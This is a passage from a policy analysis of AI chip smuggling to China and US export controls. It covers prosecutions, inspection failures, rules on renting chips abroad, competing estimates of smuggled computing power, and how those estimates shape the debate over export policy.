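| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | Orders by the Southeast Asian company, 2024–2025 | One guilty plea, October 2026; two defendants have not pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro servers | At least $510 million | Alleged diversion over a few weeks in spring 2025 | As above |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports, October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
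| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Alleged exports, October 2024 to January 2025 | Charges announced, November 2025 |

These amounts can't be added together. The $2.5 billion is the value of orders, and the $510 million is a minimum for one short period within them, so adding the two would count the same servers twice. Hao Global's figure includes chips that were never exported. The 400 A100s in the Janford case exclude two further shipments that prosecutors say officers stopped.

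Court documents mostly give values in dollars, so converting them into computing power requires a price. If an eight-chip H100 server cost $300,000, an illustrative figure, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers with 13,600 H100s. If the servers held B200s and cost $500,000 each, it would buy about 8,200 chips, or roughly 20,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per B200. Either result is between 2% and 4% of the 530,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2025 production. The 400 Janford A100s, at about 0.32 H100e each, add only about 130 H100e.

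### How inspections failed

The Commerce Department can send an officer to check whether a foreign buyer still has the goods. If the indictment is right, that check failed in the Super Micro case. The Indian Express reports that Sun helped stage dummy servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce officer who came to inspect servers supposedly in storage, when the real ones were already in China.

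Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working machines and moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them so they would pass as the real servers. Surveillance cameras recorded this, which gave prosecutors evidence for a criminal case but didn't help recover the servers.

A serial-number check compares the numbers on the machines with those in the seller's records. A sticker does not reliably identify the machine it is on. Servers and accelerators also store their serial numbers electronically, but an officer has to switch the machine on to read them. This is harder when servers are in storage, because the owner has an ordinary reason to keep them boxed and unplugged.

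Even a few tests of whether the servers worked would have helped. If an officer tests n servers chosen at random and a share f of all the servers are dummies, the chance of missing every dummy is (1 − f)ⁿ. One test is enough when every server is a dummy. When half are, five tests have about a 97% chance of finding at least one, and when a tenth are, it takes 29 tests to reach 95%. Testing should therefore easily expose a warehouse full of dummies, but it is much less likely to catch a buyer who has diverted a few machines from a large data centre.

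Timing was also a weakness, because prosecutors date the $510 million in shipments to April and May 2025, about seven months before they say Sun staged the dummies. An inspection that late can establish that servers are missing, but only after they have left.

Power use can help check whether a data centre has the chips it claims, without relying on labels. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips running hard need roughly 13 megawatts before cooling. A site that claims to run that many but uses only 2 megawatts would need to explain the difference. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two could reveal missing chips at an operating data centre, but it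 wouldn't help with servers in a warehouse, which aren't expected to draw power.

### Megaspeed

The evidence about Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, comes from reporting and investigations, not a criminal judgment. It grew within three years from an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary into one of Asia's biggest buyers of American semiconductors, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole*, which draws on CNN. It placed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia, and American and Singaporean officials were concerned that it was passing some of them to Chinese buyers. Estimating how many chips it diverted, if any, requires knowing whether the chips it imported are still in those data centres.

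Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports to China. In November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and would cooperate with the American government, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. Singapore has said it is also investigating. A census could largely settle the matter if it reads the serial numbers stored in working chips and officials can compare them with Nvidia's sales records. Counting labels would have the weakness that the Super Micro case exposed.

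Megaspeed's accounts can't replace a count of its chips. Its assets grew about ninetyfold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, while its 2024 revenue was $294 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the assets were all accelerators costing $40,000 each, including their share of a server, and that customers paid $2 an hour per chip. Megaspeed would then own 75,000 chips, but its revenue would cover a full year's rent on only about 17,000. Missing chips could explain the gap, but so could chips that arrived late in the year, unrented chips, or assets that weren't chips.

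Megaspeed drew far more attention when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November 2026 amid reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspect her of working for China, though even if true, that wouldn't show where any chips are. Beijing denies the allegation, and the US attorney general said that day that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026).

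Head Topics also relays a report by The Information that the relationship helped bring about at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. "Sales to China" could mean chips shipped into China, which would be diversion unless Washington had licensed the sale, or chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers, which might have been a lawful rental business.

### Renting chips abroad

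A Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia sends its data and programs to the data centre over a network and gets back the results, without ever receiving the chip. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this appeared to be legal because the October 2023 rule barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly say that this covered selling computing time.

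The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it.

In November 2026 BIS adopted a stricter reading of its older rule, saying the rule had already required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the centre's computing power. BIS said companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Renting was widely treated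 as legal before November 2026, but the legality of some of it is now disputed.

The difference between smuggling and renting affects which totals a chip belongs in.

| Chip | In China? | Chinese companies can use it? | Domestic production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip diverted to China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia chip rented abroad | No | Yes, while the contract lasts | No |
| Nvidia chip sold to China with American approval | Yes | Yes | No |
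| Ascend 910C with TSMC dies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascend 910C with SMIC dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row affects how strongly sightings of Nvidia chips in China suggest smuggling. President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, according to the Associated Press. An H200 seen in a Chinese data centre since then may have arrived legally, whereas one seen there in 2025 would have been much stronger evidence of smuggling.

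### The rule of November 2026

The foundry changes of November 2026 were part of a broader rule that BIS (2026) announced on 15 November. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The rule is interim final, so it already applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

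BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds two controls on finished accelerators, one for renting and one for diversion. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new terms don't limit the rule to some future kind of system.

The control on renting applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. These are companies that are based in, or have a parent company in, Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

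TPP is a chip's peak arithmetic rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The National Law Review uses 15,832 to calculate how many chips would exceed the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
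| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is about 758 H100e, a small amount for a company training large models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much a year without a licence. The new limit counts total access across "linked data centers" that share work as one system, so splitting a contract among connected sites doesn't help a customer stay under it.

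As BIS now reads it, the older control depends on a Chinese company's share of a data centre. The new one depends on the absolute amount of computing power, so the two cover different arrangements. The examples below assume that one Chinese company rents H100s.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented | Share | TPP rented | Older control | New control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 63 million | No | Yes |
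| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | No | No |

Sellers are now expected to obtain a data centre's own checks on its clients, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. If the data centre refuses or can't provide these checks, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that starts renting to Chinese companies after buying its chips also needs a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

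To prevent diversion, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight says the rule also sets a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

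Previously, a seller shipping to one of the five countries needed a licence only if the chips were for a company from China or another restricted country, which is what a proxy hides. Now the seller needs one because of the destination alone, so BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave. If the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case was based in one of the listed countries and had no American parent, its orders would have needed that review under the new requirement. BIS could still approve a convincing proxy, but it would no longer be relying on an inspection months later.

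The new requirement does less about proxies like Janford Realtor and Hao Global, because a sale between two American companies isn't an export and the licence requirement applies only when someone ships the chips abroad. Diversion could also move to countries that aren't on the list. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries, and those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Singapore's government responded that it was studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

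It is too early to say how much rented computing power China will lose. Data centres that already provide significant amounts to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the rule, so a court could narrow it. Estimates of rented capacity from 2026 may not hold for 2027, depending on which of these data centres obtain licences.

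## How many chips were smuggled, and what that does to estimates of domestic output

Hardly anyone still denies that restricted Nvidia chips reach China, and the debate is now about how many. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia scandal*. The number affects estimates of China's own output because smuggled and Chinese chips both add to the computing power in Chinese data centres, so an analyst who measures only the total has to work out how much came from each.

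Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate, 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out rented ones. Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways, from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale inside China. The two results should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip normally has to be both diverted and resold.

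### Dividing the known cases by a detection rate

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro servers account for roughly 141,000 H100e and the chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed for 111,000, so two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. Epoch AI then adjusted the list in three steps:

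1. It discounted the doubtful cases one by one. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips did.
2. It discounted the whole list for errors in the allegations, assuming that about 80% of what they describe is accurate (90% range 61–94%).
3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light, with a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10–80%.

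With a middle value at each step, Super Micro contributes 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the other cases about 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input. Its 90% range was 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its median was 530,000, so its discounts must be somewhat heavier than the middle values used here.

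Most of that range comes from the detection rate, as the same 153,000 H100e shows:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI chose 25% by analogy, based partly on estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling, because it leaves financial records and catching an offender once can expose years of earlier shipments. That is a sensible argument for assuming a higher detection rate than for drug smuggling, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI's article is inconsistent about the upper end of its range, giving 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote.

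Dividing by a detection rate also assumes that undetected cases resemble the detected ones, which is risky when two cases dominate the list. Smugglers may have run another scheme as large as the Super Micro one without being caught, or only small sellers may remain undetected.

The total depends heavily on one disputed case, Megaspeed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many it had found there. The middle-value calculation gives 435,000 H100e without Megaspeed and 790,000 if all 50,000 chips went to China.

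The Information made a newer allegation, almost as large as Epoch AI's whole list, in its report on the $7.5 billion of Nvidia sales: about 240,000 chips had entered China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, and Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much the figure overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. Most of the chips were H100s and H200s, so together they would equal slightly less than 240,000 H100e. If none were already on Epoch AI's list, adding them at the same 80% accuracy and 25% detection rate would raise the estimate by up to 770,000 H100e, to nearly 1.4 million.

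That increase is too large. At a fixed detection rate of 25%, every 100,000 H100e of new allegations adds 320,000 to the total, because each chip found is treated as evidence of three more not yet found. But finding more cases can also mean that investigators have found a larger share. If the true total was 610,000 all along, the new allegation would raise the share detected from 25% to about 56%. An analyst who updates the list of cases therefore has to reconsider the detection rate too.

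### Multiplying sellers by what they sell

The resale estimate starts from reporting on the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online but spoke to only 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips but spoke to only 11. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when fewer reports gave a number.

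Epoch AI took its range for the volume per seller, 204 to 12,000 chips a year, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For April to July 2025, when Washington had banned Nvidia's H20, Epoch AI allowed for sellers moving chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year, because the Financial Times had reported that one company moved nearly $400 million of chips in that period. To account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and never appear on the market, it assumed that about 82% of chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find.

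For 2024, the middle of these ranges is about 75 sellers with roughly 1,560 chips each. That makes 118,000 chips, or 144,000 after dividing by 82%. But a few very large sellers pull the average above 1,560. If volumes follow the lopsided distribution that fits the range, the average is about 2,700 chips and the total, after the same division, is nearly 250,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few large sellers, who have the most reason to avoid reporters.

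For the two years combined, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by taking a weighted average of random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate because indictments list specific quantities.

| | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
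| Blend | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Averaging the two medians with more weight on diversion would give less than 615,000. The blend is higher because both distributions have long tails of very large values, and these raise the average of two draws more often than very small values lower it. Averaging also narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The narrower range makes sense if each method is roughly right and their errors partly cancel. For a reader who suspects that one method is wrong, the wider range of 180,000 to 2.3 million is more appropriate.

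### How far CNAS and ChinaTalk agree

CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Its model covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, a front company sets up as a real cloud provider, buys large lots directly from server makers and sends some of them to China. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, with a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

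ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which estimated 312,000 H100e. The two years total 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's recalculation of the other two models, so its CNAS figure differs slightly from the published one.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
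| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Through 2025, chips | | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| Through 2025, H100e | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in computing power, because the two assume different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth 2.5 or more H100s, and ChinaTalk assumes fewer. ChinaTalk also seems to have made a small error that narrows the gap. It counted all 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s, each worth a third as much. Correcting that lowers ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100 equivalents.

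These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, Epoch AI's resale method borrows CNAS's range for the volume per seller, and all three depend on much the same newspaper reports. News of a single court case, the Super Micro indictment, led ChinaTalk to raise the lower limits in its model, which increased its 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

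### Customs records on both sides of a border

Trade statistics offer a check independent of journalists and prosecutors. When a server crosses a border, both the exporting and importing countries should record it. Juniewicz compared the two sets of records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

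Smuggling could cause a gap like this. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials about where the servers are going, but has less need to deceive Chinese officials, since the American ban isn't Chinese law. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and the exporter had allegedly declared them as electronic components, according to Outlook India. If such a shipment gets through, Malaysia's records list it as components, while China's may list it as servers.

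If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers, it would amount to about 85,000 H100e at the illustrative price of $300,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, or about 180,000 at the rate Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro servers. These figures are 13% and 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

There are also innocent explanations. The SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. It adds that the customs code for servers covers ordinary machines as well as those with AI chips. The table shows what happens if China always records the country of manufacture and the importer declares it honestly.

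| What happens | Exporter's record | China's record | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian factory sells an ordinary server through Hong Kong | Malaysia: export to Hong Kong | Server from Malaysia | Widens Malaysia's gap, with no smuggling |
| A broker diverts a Taiwanese AI server from Malaysia | Taiwan: export to Malaysia | Server from Taiwan | Widens Taiwan's gap and leaves Malaysia's alone |
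| A broker ships a Malaysian-made AI server as components | Malaysia: export of components | Server from Malaysia | Widens Malaysia's gap |
| A smuggler hides an AI server from Chinese customs too | Any | None | No effect |

The Malaysian gap can include legal trade and miss real smuggling. Until April 2025, some of the servers in it could have held legal H20s. A Taiwanese server can also pass through Malaysia without affecting the gap. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte says it legally delivered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, and the rack later turned up in Shanghai. If China's customs office recorded the rack accurately, it counted it as Taiwanese.

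Growth in shipments to Malaysia is just as ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers were rushing to order ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule. Taiwan's export data don't show whether the servers stayed in Malaysia.

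Nanos and colleagues make much larger claims. They write that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. But by their own explanation, the two countries count different things. Taiwan ships few servers directly to China, so even a modest flow of ordinary servers through other countries would make the ratio very high.

Their better evidence is the price of the servers. Chinese records of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per machine, and the average jumped in 2026. If an AI server costs $500,000 and an ordinary one $10,000, an average of $400,000 would mean that about 80% of the machines, and nearly all of the value, were AI servers. Ordinary servers can't explain such a high average, even after the rise in memory prices.

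Some of the AI servers were legal. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale. In eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, they would be worth $1.5 billion. Nanos and colleagues put the 2026 trade at about $11 billion or more. Subtracting the H200s leaves $9.5 billion, which would buy between 250,000 and 380,000 H100e, depending on whether the servers held H100s or B200s. If that is right, smuggling in 2026 was probably of the same order as in 2025, and could equal two fifths of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce.

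Nanos and colleagues also write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They don't give a number of chips, and any estimate of it depends on what the gigawatts measure. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides the total by the rated power of the chip alone. The power of the whole server may be a better measure. That is about 10 kilowatts for eight H100s and an illustrative 14 kilowatts for eight B200s.

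| What 1.5 gigawatts measures | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chips alone, 700 watts each | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| B200 chips alone, 1,000 watts each | 1.5 million | 3.75 million |
| Whole H100 servers | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Whole B200 servers | 860,000 | 2.1 million |

Three of the four results are above the top of Epoch AI's range, though that range stops at the end of 2025 and the gigawatt figure probably includes most of 2026. SemiAnalysis says it consistently finds more GPUs leaving the factories than it can find in data centres outside China. Some of the missing chips may be in warehouses, in transit or in data centres that SemiAnalysis hasn't found, so the whole difference can't be counted as smuggling.

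Records of individual shipments avoid that problem but capture very little. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that uses public records to trace illicit trade, searched six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. It says its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

### Subtracting imports from installed computing power

It is tempting to estimate China's output by working out how much computing power is installed in the country and subtracting what it legally imported. The remainder looks like domestic output, but it contains smuggled chips as well:

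installed computing power − legal imports = Chinese accelerators + smuggled chips

Legal imports are the easiest part to measure, because the sellers publish accounts. ChinaTalk estimates them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that computing power came from 1.5 million H20s, and most of the rest came from Nvidia's A100, A800 and H800.

Epoch AI says the publicly alleged diversions, nearly 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.2 million H100e from the two sources combined. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to 1.86 million. An analyst who measured that total correctly and subtracted 460,000 for legal imports would be left with 1.4 million H100e, and how much of that came from Chinese accelerators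 would depend on how many chips were smuggled.

| Smuggled H100e | Left for Chinese accelerators |
|---|---|
| None, as the simple subtraction assumes | 1.4 million |
| 290,000 | 1.11 million |
| 660,000 | 740,000 |
| 1.6 million | Less than zero |

If smuggling matched Epoch AI's median estimate, the simple subtraction would overstate the output of Chinese designers by almost 90%. The last row is impossible, so an analyst who knew the installed total could rule out the highest smuggling estimates. But plausible estimates of Chinese output would still run from a few hundred thousand to more than a million. The 90% range for smuggling is 1.3 million H100e wide, slightly more than all legal imports and Chinese accelerators combined. To estimate a Chinese output of 740,000 to within 20%, an analyst would need to know smuggling to within about 150,000. Epoch AI's range is more than four times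 too wide for that.

The error is largest for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e that year, compared with Huawei's production of 530,000. Subtracting legal imports from the growth in installed computing power and crediting Huawei with the rest would nearly double the estimate of its output, even before counting chips from other Chinese designers.

Subtraction works better for estimating smuggled chips than for estimating domestic output. ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-designed accelerators, 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, is about half as wide as its range for smuggled chips because company reports support much of the count. Subtracting legal imports and Chinese accelerators from an independent total therefore gives a rough check on smuggling.

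Independent totals are scarce, however. ChinaTalk's own total of 2.8 million H100e matches a separate estimate of the computing power China would need to train and run its AI models. The match is weak evidence for any one part of the total, because an overcount of smuggled chips could offset an undercount of rented ones. A total based on need also includes chips abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. Subtracting these and the legal imports from 2.8 million leaves 540,000 to 1.74 million for Chinese-made and smuggled chips together.

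ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, down from more than a third in its April estimate. On a total of 2.8 million H100e, a drop of that size would add about 400,000 to the remainder. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, which would leave a little over half for legal imports and Chinese accelerators combined.

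Even with a perfect smuggling estimate, the remainder wouldn't equal domestic production. The 740,000 H100e in the example would still include every Ascend with TSMC dies, and the stockpile of those dies was large enough to account for most of that total. The remainder can also be too low. ChinaTalk's count doesn't allow for chips that have burned out, and smuggled chips may be idle because Nvidia wouldn't service a cluster of them. If an analyst counts only running chips but subtracts every legal import ever made, imports that have since failed lower the estimate of Chinese output.

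Better data on where chips are would narrow the range of estimates more than better modelling. CNAS has proposed software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip isn't in China. If Nvidia's customers abroad had to use it, officials could count the chips that didn't respond. Some of those would be broken or switched off, but the count would be closer to a measurement than the assumed detection rate it replaced.

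### The same error in market shares and revenue

Estimates of Chinese chipmakers' market share depend on how many foreign chips are counted. Báo Hà Tĩnh published a count for the first half of 2026 in which Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market. That implies a market of about 2 million chips, of which Huawei's 572,000 were 29%. If Grunewald is right, at most about 40,000 of the Nvidia chips can be newly licensed H200s, and smuggled chips may account for some of the rest.

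| Which Nvidia chips count | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| All 678,000 | 34% | 29% |
| 40,000 licensed H200s | 3% | 42% |
| None | 0% | 43% |

Huawei's shipments are the same in every row. If an analyst combined the 43% share from one source with the 2 million market size from another, Huawei's shipments would appear to be 870,000, which is 50% more than the reported count. Multiplying a share by a market size is safe only when both figures are calculated with smuggled chips counted in the same way.

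Changes in market share can mislead too. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. If the pause and the November 2026 rule reduce smuggling, Chinese companies' share of any count that includes smuggled chips will rise in 2027, even if SMIC makes no additional dies.

Revenue has the same problem, because a server sold to a front company in Southeast Asia appears in its maker's accounts as a sale there. Suppose Chinese buyers spend $40 billion on accelerators in a year and foreign chipmakers report $10 billion of sales to China. An analyst might credit Chinese designers with the other $30 billion. But suppose smugglers also brought in chips they had bought for $6 billion. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. At those prices,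 Chinese buyers would have paid $9 billion to $12 billion for the smuggled chips. Chinese designers would have earned only $18 billion to $21 billion, and the analyst's figure would be 43% to 67% too high.

Chinese chip designers' accounts are a safer basis for estimating domestic output, since the revenue of a company like Cambricon doesn't include sales of smuggled H100s. Revenue for a wider group, such as China's "AI hardware industry", may include companies that resell smuggled chips. For example, one Chinese company reportedly sold nearly $400 million of chips in China during the H20 ban, and none of that revenue came from Chinese chips.

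Even a designer's own revenue has to be converted into chips at the right price. If a company raised its prices by 30%, well within the range of the September 2026 increases, and then reported 30% more revenue, it would have sold no more accelerators than before.

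## How the estimates are used in the dispute over export controls

American officials, companies and researchers cite estimates of China's output when they argue about export controls. At least four decisions depend on these estimates, and each requires a different figure.

| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether Nvidia may sell to China | How many accelerators Chinese companies can supply, whatever parts they contain, and whether Nvidia's sales would reduce that number |
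| How tightly to restrict chipmaking machines | How many logic dies SMIC makes, leaving out TSMC's |
| How tightly to restrict memory | How much HBM CXMT can make, and how much foreign HBM Huawei still has |
| How much to spend on enforcement | How many chips, dies and memory stacks reach China through proxies |

Advocates often use a number from one row to settle the decision in another. Huawei's total sales matter for the first decision, because Chinese customers can use Ascend chips regardless of who made the dies, but those sales are a poor guide to the second.

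### Nvidia's case for selling

In its 2025 report to the US government, Nvidia argued that Huawei would benefit if Washington kept Nvidia out of China. The Wire China quotes the company as warning that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia didn't say when Huawei could do this or mention that Huawei's chips were slower than its own.

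Nvidia's own numbers don't support the warning. It expected SMIC to be making 50,000 910Cs a month by the end of 2026, equivalent to 480,000 H100e a year, and several million 910Bs by 2027. Three million 910Bs would add about 1 million H100e. If Huawei also used its whole stock of TSMC dies in the same year, that would add at most 870,000 H100e. The total, about 2.4 million H100e, is a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce in 2026.

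The better argument for selling chips to China is about the 2030s. In a statement to House committees on 1 December 2026 (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*), Huang argued that restrictions can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market to build scale". Huawei could then develop its own technical standards and sell them abroad, as he believes happened with 5G phone networks. This would matter even if Huawei made fewer chips than Nvidia, as long as Chinese programmers got used to writing software for Ascends, which would make them less likely to return to Nvidia later.

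There are already signs of this. Global Times reports that the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, list DeepSeek's V4-Pro model as supported on several Ascend systems. But running a finished model is easier than training one. The Chinese government also protects Huawei's home market, as it did after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

### What happened to the H200

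In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Wire China attributes the decision to Nvidia's report and Huang's personal diplomacy, but Trump was also negotiating with Xi, so it's hard to know how much the Huawei figures mattered. The same month, unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. A government that believed this would see little harm in selling H200s, though the figure was probably a count of logic dies rather than finished chips.

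Jeffrey Kessler's public defence of the policy didn't depend on Huawei's output. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, he argued in January 2026 that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications case by case that month, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. Its conditions included:

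- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the supplier shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to have procedures for screening who used the chips.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The United States also charged a 25% tariff on eligible chips that passed through the country on their way to China.

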